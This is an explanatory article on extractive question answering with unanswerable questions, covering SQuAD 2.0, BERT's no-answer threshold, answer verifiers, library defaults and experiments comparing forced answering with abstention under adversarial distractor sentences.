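# Forced answering and abstention on unanswerable questions in extractive question answering

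## What are extractive readers and unanswerable questions?

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a program, called a reader, answers a question about a text by copying the answer out of that text. The reader takes a question and a passage, usually one paragraph, and returns a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage's words. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), formally defines the passage as a sequence of tokens (roughly, words) t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and the reader as a function that maps the passage and the question to a continuous subsequence tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ.

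That definition assumes that the passage contains the right subsequence, but often it does not. An unanswerable question is one that no reader could answer from the given passage, even if another article contains the answer. A reader can abstain on such a question if it is allowed to return no answer. Under forced answering, it must always return its best-scoring span, however poor.

Liu and colleagues compare span extraction with three other reading tests: filling a gap in a text, choosing among listed answers, and answering in one's own words. They rate it a moderate choice. Researchers can build and mark span questions fairly easily, and there is no list of options to give the answer away, but every answer has to use the passage's own wording.

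### One passage and three questions

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) uses an example from Wikipedia's article on the Endangered Species Act. One paragraph of the article lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of ...", and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. According to the paragraph, these laws cost society little and met little opposition.

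An extractive reader can answer the question "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" by copying "the hunting of right and gray whales" from the passage. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is unanswerable because the passage never names the treaty. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears a few words later and looks like a plausible answer, but it is the name of a different law from a different year. Another unanswerable question about the same passage is "Which laws faced significant opposition?" The phrase "later laws" is a tempting answer, but those laws met little opposition.

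It is sometimes unclear whether a passage supports an answer. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) considers a sentence about Union forces meeting a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee. Many American readers could name the war, although the sentence does not mention it. Davis found no discussion of such questions in the literature and presumed that people who write test questions seldom produce them. An extractive reader can only copy text from the passage, so it cannot give the correct answer if the war's name does not appear there.

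### Exact match and F1

The two standard scores for a reader's answers come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to any of the human-supplied reference answers, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for words the answer shares with a reference answer. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

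To compute F1, one treats the two answers as bags of words, without regard to order, and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the reader's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the reader returned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 2016 paper cites "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough" as a typical disagreement between two people. If the first is the reference and the reader returns the second, EM is 0. Without "the", the reference has four words and the answer has two, both of which occur in the reference. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a second annotator had marked "monsoon trough" alone, EM and F1 would both be 1, because each question takes the best score over all its references. The score for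 a whole test is the average over its questions, usually written as a percentage.

F1 can give partial credit to a plainly wrong answer. If the reference is "Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929" and the reader returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940", they share two of their six words, "Act" and "of", so F1 is 0.33.

### Why SQuAD 1.1 rewarded the most related span

SQuAD 1.1, the early version of the dataset, has roughly 100,000 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers (people paid for small tasks online) read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each one in the text, so every question came with an answer. Other workers then answered the development and test questions from scratch. For 2.6% of those questions, at least one worker marked the question as having no answer in the paragraph, but SQuAD 1.1 treats all its questions as answerable.

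This guarantee means that a reader only has to learn to rank the right span above the rest (a paragraph of 120 words contains 7,260 possible spans). It never has to judge whether the top span is good enough. A question that begins with "who" can only be answered by a person or organisation, and if just one name appears near the question's words in the passage, the reader has little else to work out. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang saw the guarantee as a root cause of the weaknesses that other researchers had found, because models could select the span that seemed most related to the question without checking that the text entailed it. Davis makes a similar point about datasets of questions on images. A system trained with this guarantee always answers, because answering was correct in every training example.

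Jia and Liang (2017) found direct evidence that readers relied on relatedness. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added automatically generated distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs, designed not to change the correct answer or mislead people. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. When the added text could be ungrammatical, four models averaged 7%. A reader that checked for support should have ignored those sentences, so the result fits the diagnosis well, but it does not show that the flaw was permanent. A year later, Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that models trained on similar distractors were no longer easy to fool in this way. They wanted questions that would stay hard even for a model trained on thousands of the same kind.

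### Building SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 keeps questions from SQuAD 1.1 and adds 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. The new questions had to seem relevant to the paragraph, since otherwise a model could identify them as unanswerable by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, if a question asks which company someone founded in 1992, the paragraph should mention some company, or a model could abstain just because nothing of the right type is there.

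Earlier collections had often failed the second requirement. In one program-generated collection, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer in the text. So the SQuAD team paid crowd workers to write the questions by hand. Each worker received a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer but that mentioned people, places or things in it. The workers also saw the old, answerable questions as a model. The instructions give an example from a paragraph on decentralization, in which the question of what decentralization is according to the United Nations Development Programme is changed by replacing the Programme with "the local government". The old answer is still in the paragraph, but it is now wrong. Workers also highlighted this plausible but wrong answer, and the dataset records it alongside the question. To remove noise,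 the team threw out the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article.

Rajpurkar and colleagues then read 100 of the unanswerable questions in the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | Hospital pharmacies have decided to outsource risky preparations; the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
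| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforest spread; the question asks whose extinction made it decline | 20% |
| Swapped name, number or date | The passage quotes the Third Assessment Report on sea level; the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought and came back; the question asks after which battle they left for good | 4% |
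| Other cases with no answer implied | The passage names the bacterium behind the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
| Answerable after all (a labelling error) | | 7% |

Davis regards every type in this list except the last as a question with an invalid premise. That fits most of them but seems too strong for the type that makes up 24%. Someone did discover the plague bacterium, and the passage only omits the name. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) sorted 230 of the unanswerable questions differently, with a separate category for missing information that held 16.1% of them. False premises made up 21.3%, and "entity salad", Yatskar's term for nonsensical or invented references, made up another 21.3%. Yatskar judged 10.9% to be answerable, somewhat more than the 7% in the original count.

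Unanswerable questions are less common in SQuAD 2.0's training set than in its development and test sets. They make up one third of the training set (43,498 of 130,319) because they were collected for only 285 of the 442 training articles. Articles without unanswerable questions were removed from the development and test sets, so about half of the questions there are unanswerable (5,945 of 11,873 in development and 4,332 of 8,862 in test). This report calls readers trained on SQuAD 1.1 "v1 readers" and those trained on SQuAD 2.0 "v2 readers".

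### The scoring rule and the first results

SQuAD 2.0 scores answerable questions as SQuAD 1.1 did, by exact match (EM) and F1. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0 on both metrics. A program that always abstains therefore scores 48.9 on the test set, where 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable.

The best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 did not score very far above that. It was Clark and Gardner's DocumentQA reader, which used pretrained word representations called ELMo and abstained when its estimated probability that the question had no answer passed a threshold.

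| Test set, F1 | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model tested (DocumentQA with ELMo) | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Always abstaining | – | 48.9 |

The gap between the model and humans grew from 5.4 points to 23.2. The two human scores are not quite comparable, since the older one uses a single person's answers and the newer one uses a majority vote among 4.8 people on average, but human scores barely changed while the model lost almost twenty points. The hand-written questions were also much harder than automatic ones. On development data, the same architecture scored 67.6 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, but 83.0 when the hand-written questions were replaced with existing questions paired with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when they were replaced with questions that a program had edited by rule.

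The spans that workers highlighted as tempting wrong answers often misled models. When a model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the highlighted span in 49% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. People who made the same mistake chose that span at nearly the same rate, 46%.

Later models have surpassed these scores. On Stanford University's leaderboard for the hidden test set, an ensemble of models narrowly exceeded human performance on both measures in March 2019, and the top entry, from June 2021, has 90.9 EM against 86.8 for humans. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) trained the open-weight language model Llama 3.3 70B on SQuAD 2.0 and reached 94.2 EM on 10,000 of the public development questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.2 and 86.7 on the same questions without this training.

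At scores this high, labelling errors begin to matter. If about 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have answers, a flawless reader would abstain on only 93% of them. The fine-tuned Llama abstained on 94.6%. The comparison is rough because the 7% comes from a small sample, but it suggests that part of the latest gain comes from reproducing the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The untuned models' answers also suggest labelling errors. An AI judge that saw only the passage, the question and the answer accepted 385 of the 426 answers that Claude gave to questions labelled unanswerable, and 517 of Gemini's 564. Those are 7.7% and 10.3% of all the questions labelled unanswerable in the sample, close to the error rates that Rajpurkar's team and Yatskar found by hand. Sekharan and colleagues do not treat the judge's verdicts as verified, and the agreement could be chance.

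### Questions written to mislead and questions asked in earnest

The people who wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 could see the passage and made sure it didn't answer them. Outside a benchmark, people ask a question first and then look for a text that answers it. Researchers call such questions information-seeking, and two large datasets collect them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki et al., 2019) pairs Google queries of eight words or more, each typed by several people, with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. An annotator marked the answer on the page or marked that there was none. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi et al., 2020) covers 11 languages. Its question writers saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they actually wanted to know. For example, an opening about apples as a fruit might lead someone to ask what disease Steve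 Jobs died of. A search then picked the article that was supposed to answer the question.

The unanswerable questions in these datasets are unplanned. They occur whenever the search returns a page without the answer, which happens often. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, give examples from Natural Questions. One person asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The date exists, but the Wikipedia page for that season does not include it. Another asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did because the sixth had been delayed to 2009. So people do ask questions with false premises naturally, but these may make up a smaller share of unanswerable questions than in SQuAD 2.0. Yatskar also examined QuAC, a dataset of dialogues in which the person asking cannot see the text, and found that 71.2% of its unanswerable questions simply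 sought missing information, though the sample had only 73 questions.

The wording also differs because, as Clark and colleagues point out, people who have not seen the answer do not borrow its vocabulary, and they leave things vague. "What is sugar made from?" could be a request for a chemical formula or the name of a plant. Such questions give less help to a reader that relies on words shared between the question and the passage.

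Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that a model can identify questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning". Figures that Asai and Choi collected partly support this. Strong readers of the time told answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 82.5% on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. Crowd workers had made the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look like ordinary ones, but readers could detect them by comparing them with a short paragraph. A model that saw only the question reached just 63.0% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 72.7% on Natural Questions and 70.2% on TyDi QA.

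Not all of that gap comes from how people wrote the questions. Asai and Choi used a different reader for each dataset, and a SQuAD reader searches one paragraph, while a Natural Questions reader searches 131 on average. The labels are also less consistent. Two annotators of Natural Questions agreed on whether a question had an answer only 78.9% of the time, so a reader that scored 82.5% was already predicting the label better than one annotator predicts another's. In these datasets, "no answer" also includes questions for which the page held the information but spread it over several paragraphs.

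## How does a reader decide that a passage holds no answer?

A reader that can abstain usually gives "no answer" its own score and compares it with the score of its best span. The standard version of this method comes from *BERT* (2018), Google's paper introducing the language model of the same name. BERT first learns general patterns of language from books and Wikipedia. A short second round of training, called fine-tuning, then turns it into a reader. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, noted that most extractive readers still used BERT's training method.

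### Scoring the spans

The model takes the question and the passage as one sequence: a special token, the question, a separator and the passage. For each token, it produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. That context includes the question, so the same word in a passage gets a different vector when the question changes.

Fine-tuning adds only two more vectors, one for starts and one for ends. The start score sᵢ of token i is the dot product of its vector with the start vector (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). The end vector gives the end score eᵢ in the same way. In the larger version of BERT, the two new vectors hold 2,048 numbers between them, while the model as a whole has 340 million parameters. A span from token i to token j has the score

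score(i, j) = sᵢ + eⱼ, where j ≥ i

and the reader proposes the span with the highest score.

Scoring starts and ends separately takes little compute. A passage of 120 tokens needs only 240 scores, although it contains thousands of spans. But the reader can join the start of one candidate to the end of another. *Question answering*, Hugging Face's guide to training a reader with its software, includes an example. The question asks how many programming languages a model called BLOOM supports, and the passage mentions 176 billion parameters, 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The highest-scoring start is "176" and the highest-scoring end is "13", so the reader returns all fourteen words from one to the other. This reader is a small model trained on only 4,000 questions, and a better one should make this mistake less often.

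### "No answer" as a span

Every real answer lies in the passage, so the special first token is free for another use. BERT treats an unanswerable question as if its answer started and ended at that token. If the token's start and end scores are s₀ and e₀, then

no-answer score = s₀ + e₀

"No answer" becomes one more candidate span, and the reader needs no separate component to detect unanswerable questions.

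BERT's earlier training gives some reason to choose this token. The model learned to predict, from the first token's vector, whether the second of two texts followed the first or was picked at random. It was right 97% to 98% of the time, but this task is much easier than spotting an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, where question and passage always share a topic. *BERT* reports that F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 88.5 to 87.9 without this training, but gives no such figure for SQuAD 2.0, so it is unclear how much the training helps a reader to abstain.

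### The training loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the correct start and end become more probable. The softmax function turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The same formula turns the end scores into probabilities q(k). The standard loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₖ yₖ log p(k) − Σₖ zₖ log q(k)

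where yₖ is 1 if token k is the correct start and 0 otherwise, and zₖ is the equivalent for the end. If the correct answer runs from token a to token b, all the other terms vanish and the loss is −log p(a) − log q(b). For example, if the model gives the correct start a probability of 0.8 and the correct end 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69, or about 0.92. For an unanswerable question, a and b are both 0, the position of the special token.

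Because the probabilities add up to 1, each unanswerable question in training raises the first token's scores and lowers those of the passage's tokens, while each answerable question lowers the first token's scores. Adding 10 to every start score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a no-answer score of 5.1 is meaningful only in comparison with the best span's score.

A v1 reader has little chance to learn a useful no-answer score, because SQuAD 1.1 has no questions labelled unanswerable. *BERT* leaves the first token out of the probabilities when fine-tuning on SQuAD 1.1. Hugging Face's guide includes it, but makes it the correct answer only when truncating a long passage has removed the real one. Adding a threshold to a v1 reader afterwards is therefore unlikely to make it abstain reliably. Tran and Kretchmar object even to the v2 method, because it assigns a position in the text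 to an answer that does not exist, and they propose a revised loss.

### The threshold, and forcing as its limit

The reader answers if its best span beats "no answer" by more than a threshold τ:

answer if best span score > no-answer score + τ

The reader answers if its best span scores higher than "no answer" by more than a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. If τ is positive, the span must score clearly higher, but if τ is negative, the reader can answer even when "no answer" scores slightly higher.

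Suppose a reader gets the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which the passage on the Endangered Species Act does not answer. The reader's highest-scoring span is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", with a start score of 2.4 at "Bald" and an end score of 2.2 at "Act", for a total of 4.6. The special token has a start score of 2.7 and an end score of 2.4, so the no-answer score is 5.1.

| Threshold τ | Score the span must exceed | Result |
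|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | Abstains |
| −1 | 4.1 | Answers "Bald Eagle Protection Act" |
| −∞ (forced) | Any score is enough | Answers "Bald Eagle Protection Act" |

Forced answering is the same rule with the threshold at minus infinity. The no-answer score is still there, but it can no longer affect the result. (Some programs subtract the scores the other way round, so that forcing corresponds to plus infinity.)

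A difference in scores is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. In the example, the span scores 0.5 lower than "no answer", so the model gives it exp(−0.5), or 0.61, times the probability of "no answer". With a threshold of 0, the reader answers only if this ratio is above 1, and with a threshold of −1, only if it is above 0.37. A forced reader answers however small the ratio is.

Abstaining is correct in this example, but the rule uses only the two scores. An answerable question could also produce 4.6 and 5.1 with the correct span ranked first, and a threshold of 0 would then cause a false abstention. The threshold does not affect which span ranks highest, so lowering it adds answers without changing existing ones, and forcing adds every answer the reader had withheld. Added answers can never reduce EM or F1 on answerable questions, where an abstention scores 0, but each one on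 an unanswerable question turns a score of 1 into 0.

This threshold is for deciding whether the passage has an answer. Developers can also set a separate threshold on how likely the returned span is to be correct.

### Tuning the threshold

The training loss does not determine the threshold τ, so researchers usually pick the value that gives the highest F1 on the development set, as *BERT* does. The development set is a set of labelled questions kept apart from the training data. This requires no retraining, because they can run the reader once, record each question's best span and its lead over "no answer", and calculate the F1 for each possible threshold from those records.

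Rajpurkar and colleagues similarly tuned a threshold on the predicted probability that a question was unanswerable. This worked slightly better than always taking the highest-scoring option. They suggested that this might be because unanswerable questions are rarer in the training set than in the development and test sets. A reader trained on that mix should answer somewhat too often, and tuning the threshold can correct for this.

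The best threshold depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions because the overall F1 combines gains on the former with losses on the latter. In a development set with 100 answerable questions, for example, lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 might make the reader answer ten more of them with an average F1 of 0.9, for a gain of 9 points. The reader would also start to answer 8 of every 100 unanswerable questions and lose a point on each.

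| Unanswerable questions in the set | Points gained | Points lost | Better threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 100 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 200 | 9 | 16 | 0 |

Every row uses the same reader. In the first row, which has no unanswerable questions, lowering the threshold further could only help or make no difference, so tuning on such a set leads to forced answering. If a reader's lead over "no answer" exactly measured the log-odds that a question is answerable, one could calculate how to adjust the threshold for a new mix of questions. Doubling the ratio of unanswerable to answerable questions would then raise the best threshold by log 2, or about 0.69. However, training does not guarantee that the scores are this well calibrated.

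A no-answer threshold tuned on the SQuAD 2.0 development set suits data in which half the questions have no answer. It carries over well to the test set, where the share of unanswerable questions is almost the same. In 2018, the larger BERT model scored 81.9 F1 on the development set and 83.1 on the test set, with no sign that the threshold had overfitted to the development questions.

Outside the benchmark, the proportion of unanswerable questions can be very different. The same threshold lets through too many answers if a search engine often supplies the wrong page, and causes needless abstentions if the passages nearly always contain the answer. To set it properly, a developer needs a labelled sample of the questions and passages the reader will actually get. Even then, maximising F1 fixes how heavily wrong answers are penalised relative to abstentions, and the developer may want a different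 balance.

### Checking the proposed answer

The BERT method has no step for checking a proposed answer against the text. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) had added such a step to existing readers in *Read + Verify*, a few months before BERT appeared. They argued that people tend to find a plausible answer and then look for anything that contradicts it.

One system uses two models, a reader and a verifier. The reader proposes a span and estimates the probability that the question has no answer. The verifier estimates the same probability from only the question, the proposed span and the sentence that contains it. The system averages the two estimates and abstains if the average is above a tuned threshold. The verifier works on a single sentence because the question and the passage often conflict in only a few words, as when a passage describes rainforests spreading and the question asks about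 their decline.

The verifier always needs a span to check, so the reader has to propose one even when the question is unanswerable. Hu and colleagues trained the reader to do this by treating the plausible wrong answers recorded in SQuAD 2.0 as correct. On its own, this extra training reduced the reader's F1 from 67.5 to 66.1. When they also trained the no-answer score separately, outside the softmax it shares with the spans, F1 rose to 69.1. Learning to find plausible spans seems to interfere with learning to reject them, unless the no-answer score is also trained separately.

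The verifier improved all four readers that they tried on the SQuAD 2.0 development set.

| Reader | F1 alone | F1 with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentQA | 64.8 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 3.1 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 69.1 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader with ELMo | 73.7 | 74.8 | 1.1 |

The verifier helped better readers less, and BERT soon reached 81.9 without one. The verifier included GPT, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, but the check itself seems to have helped, since a version without GPT still raised the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader from 69.1 to 70.8.

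Adding a verifier improved results mostly by making the system answer more often, rather than by blocking unsupported answers. With the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, false abstentions fell from 17% of all questions to 11.3%, while wrong answers to unanswerable questions rose from 10.2% to 11.8%. The system answered 50.5% of the questions, up from 43.1%, and the share of its answers that didn't exactly match a reference rose from 37% to 40%. It answered more often partly because it was tuned for F1, which rewards extra answers whenever they gain more than they lose. A developer who wanted fewer wrong answers could set a stricter threshold. Hu and colleagues found that their best system was more precise than the reader alone as long as recall stayed below 80%.

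They also examined 50 unanswerable questions that this system had wrongly answered. None were unanswerable because of a negation, compared with 9% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and only 8% were unanswerable because of an antonym, compared with 20% in the dataset. Impossible conditions were overrepresented (14% against 4%), and so were questions on which the passage implies nothing either way (32% against 24%). This pattern makes sense for a verifier that works on one sentence, because that sentence can contain the word that contradicts a question but can't show that the rest of the passage has no answer. However, 50 questions is a small sample, and there is no matching breakdown for the reader without its verifier.

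### Selecting the evidence first

Another approach is to pick out the relevant sentences before looking for an answer. *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) describes such a pipeline for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, with the director's name in one paragraph and the birthplace in the other. Every question in HotpotQA has an answer, so a reader can learn to pick the only birthplace in the text without checking whose it is.

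The pipeline works in three steps:

1. One BERT model scores every sentence and passes on those above a cut-off.
2. A second BERT model, which gets only the question and these sentences, chooses between "yes", "no", a span and "can not answer".
3. If it chooses "can not answer", the pipeline adds the next most relevant sentence and tries again, until it has an answer or has used five sentences.

The pipeline by Nishida and colleagues treats "can not answer" as a separate category rather than as one of the candidate spans. They made unanswerable training examples without writing new questions. When the selected sentences lacked part of the evidence that annotators had marked, they changed the correct label to "can not answer". They also created extra cases by replacing one of the two necessary paragraphs with a similar one. On a version of HotpotQA in which some passages lacked the evidence,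 the pipeline outperformed a reader that chose its answer and its evidence in a single step.

The second model receives only the sentences on display, so a person can check the pipeline's work more easily. But if the first model leaves out a crucial sentence, an answerable question looks unanswerable. The repeated attempts in step 3 reduce this risk, as does a training penalty for ranking other sentences above the one with the answer.

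### What common software does by default

For years, many developers ran extractive readers through the question-answering pipeline in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which forced an answer by default. The *Transformers documentation* for version 4 lists a setting called `handle_impossible_answer`, which controls whether the pipeline may return no answer and defaults to False. The documentation's example loads a reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 and leaves the setting off, so anyone who copied the code forced a model that had learned to abstain to answer every question. The setting only turns abstention on or off and doesn't let users choose τ.

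Other software had the same default. Forte, a library that can run Hugging Face's models, by default loads a biomedical reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 and sets `handle_impossible_answer` to False. In a forum thread, *How to handle impossible Q&A model question when using the Inference API?*, a user reported that Hugging Face's hosted service also forced answers. The user later found a way to override this through the model's description page.

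Hugging Face has since removed the pipeline, according to its March *release notes* (2026). According to a reply in *Chapter 1 questions*, another thread on the company's forum, the change came in version 5.3.0, and the library can still run extractive models directly. Developers who do this have to write their own code to turn scores into an answer.

The code in Hugging Face's current guide takes the highest start score and the highest end score from the whole sequence, including the special first token, so it neither forces an answer nor handles abstention properly. If a v2 reader scores that token highest for both, the code has in effect abstained at a threshold of 0, but it returns the token as an answer. If the token scores highest only for the start, the output begins before the question and can extend into the passage. A developer has to restrict the search to the passage to force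 answers, or add the comparison with the no-answer score and τ to let the reader abstain.

The old default is still available, though. The removal broke a lesson in Hugging Face's own beginners' course, and the reply in *Chapter 1 questions* recommends fixing it by installing version 4.57.6, which restores the old pipeline.

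## How much measured accuracy does forcing an answer add?

When every question has an answer, forcing a model to answer can only raise its score, and the gain depends on how often the model would otherwise have abstained. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) measured this gain for three models in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. Forcing added 5.5 to 10.1 points of F1 on ordinary passages, and 14.4 to 17.1 points after they inserted a misleading sentence into each passage.

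The experiment by Tran and colleagues mainly tested whether training on unanswerable questions makes a reader harder to mislead. A reader that has learned to detect the small conflicts in SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions should handle a sentence that almost fits the question better.

### The six readers

The experiment used BERT and two of its successors. RoBERTa (2019) is essentially BERT pretrained for longer on more text. SpanBERT (2020) learned to fill in whole missing phrases, which suits the task of finding phrases. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller "base" version of each model once on SQuAD 1.1 and once on SQuAD 2.0, producing three v1 readers and three v2 readers. Their question counts match the 5,928 answerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set.

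When free to abstain, the v2 readers used a threshold of 0.

### How AddOneSent builds a misleading sentence

The misleading sentences follow a method called AddOneSent, which Jia and Liang devised in 2017. Their version has four steps:

1. A program changes what the question asks. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" turns into a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
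2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one stock answer for each of 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

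AddOneSent then picks one of the surviving sentences at random and puts it at the end of the passage. A harsher variant, AddSent, tries every surviving sentence on the reader and keeps the most damaging one. That variant produced the large drop in F1 described earlier. AddOneSent chooses without using the reader's output, so every reader is tested on the same sentences. These sentences reduced human F1 only from 92.6 to 89.2 in Jia and Liang's test.

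The added sentence works because it shares so many words with the question. When AddSent made one of the four main 2017 models fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. One model, BiDAF, was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question repeated four consecutive words from the original passage, which happened in 41.5% of the cases where it kept the answer and 21.0% of those where it lost it. Short questions also caused fewer failures, because changing one word in a short question leaves little overlap.

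Tran and colleagues automated the whole process, without crowd workers. Their program makes the fake answer differently, by replacing names and numbers in the real answer with similar words. For example, one question asks for the name of the water body to the east, and the answer is the Colorado River. The program added "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west."

Without human editing, many of the sentences are poor. Tran and colleagues checked 100 of them and rated 44 fluent and meaningful, 25 meaningful but not fluent, and 31 not meaningful. In a question about what kind of company Sky UK Limited is, the program wrongly treated "kind" as an adjective and produced "The unkind of company of macedonian telecommunications company is geelong." Garbled text may therefore account for some of the drop in scores. This matters less when comparing readers, because they all received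 the same text.

### Scores with and without the option to abstain

The table gives the F1 scores on answerable questions.

| Model | Reader | Original passage | With misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | v1 | 88.4 | 63.8 |
| BERT | v2, free to abstain | 78.4 | 55.2 |
| BERT | v2, forced | 88.5 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | v1 | 91.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa | v2, free to abstain | 84.8 | 58.0 |
| RoBERTa | v2, forced | 91.4 | 75.1 |
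| SpanBERT | v1 | 91.5 | 68.6 |
| SpanBERT | v2, free to abstain | 85.8 | 58.9 |
| SpanBERT | v2, forced | 91.3 | 75.8 |

When the v2 readers could abstain, training on unanswerable questions seemed to have made them less accurate, both on the original passages and under attack. The v2 RoBERTa scored 6.7 points below its v1 counterpart on the original passages and 12.5 points below it under attack. When forced to answer, all three v2 readers beat their v1 counterparts under attack, and the two kinds of reader were within 0.2 points of each other on the original passages.

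Forcing does not change how a reader ranks its spans, so the near tie means that learning to abstain did no measurable harm to the v2 readers' ability to find the right span. Their whole deficit on the original passages came from false abstentions. Replacing a false abstention with an answer can add at most one full mark, so BERT must have falsely abstained on at least 10.1% of the questions, or about 600. The minimum is 6.6% for RoBERTa and 5.5% for SpanBERT.

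With a more lenient threshold than 0, the v2 readers would have made fewer false abstentions, and forcing would have added less.

### What the readers ranked second

To find out what the misleading sentence did, Tran and colleagues sorted the questions by each reader's response before and after the attack. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%. The figures are percentages of all answerable questions.

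| Reader | Correct both times | Correct, then a wrong answer | Correct, then abstained | Not correct before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT v1 | 60.4 | 28.7 | – | 10.9 |
| BERT v2 | 53.2 | 10.9 | 14.7 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa v1 | 67.7 | 24.5 | – | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa v2 | 57.1 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| SpanBERT v1 | 65.4 | 26.7 | – | 8.0 |
| SpanBERT v2 | 57.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 13.8 |

Under the attack, v1 readers gave a new wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions. v2 readers did so on only 8% to 11%, but they switched from a correct answer to a false abstention on another 15% to 21%. For one question whose correct answer was "Nevada", the v1 RoBERTa answered "DartFord", which came from the added sentence, while the v2 RoBERTa abstained even though the correct answer was still in the passage.

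The model may have learned to do this from SQuAD 2.0, where a sentence that nearly fits the question but contradicts it on one point is often a sign that the question is unanswerable. Tran and colleagues suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 judge answerability mainly from the sentence that overlaps most with the question, and they built a second attack to exploit this.

They then took the questions on which the v2 readers had switched to abstaining under attack, and looked at the answers those readers had ranked just below "no answer". For comparison, they scored the v1 readers' first choices on the same questions, also under attack.

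| Model | Questions | v2 reader's second choice, F1 | v1 reader's first choice, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 871 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa | 1,212 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| SpanBERT | 1,194 | 47.6 | 46.1 |

Tran and colleagues call the second choices "fairly good answers", which seems a little generous. Their average F1 of 45 means they earn slightly less than half of the available credit. Forcing RoBERTa to answer its 1,212 questions yields the equivalent of about 540 right answers and 670 wrong ones. F1 still rises because a wrong answer to an answerable question scores no lower than an abstention, but a person relying on the model might well prefer the abstentions.

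Multiplying these questions' share of the test by their average F1 gives their contribution to the total gain, which is 6.2 of BERT's 14.4 points, 9.1 of RoBERTa's 17.1 and 9.6 of SpanBERT's 16.9. The rest must come from questions that the reader had not answered correctly before the attack, and it had presumably abstained on most of them.

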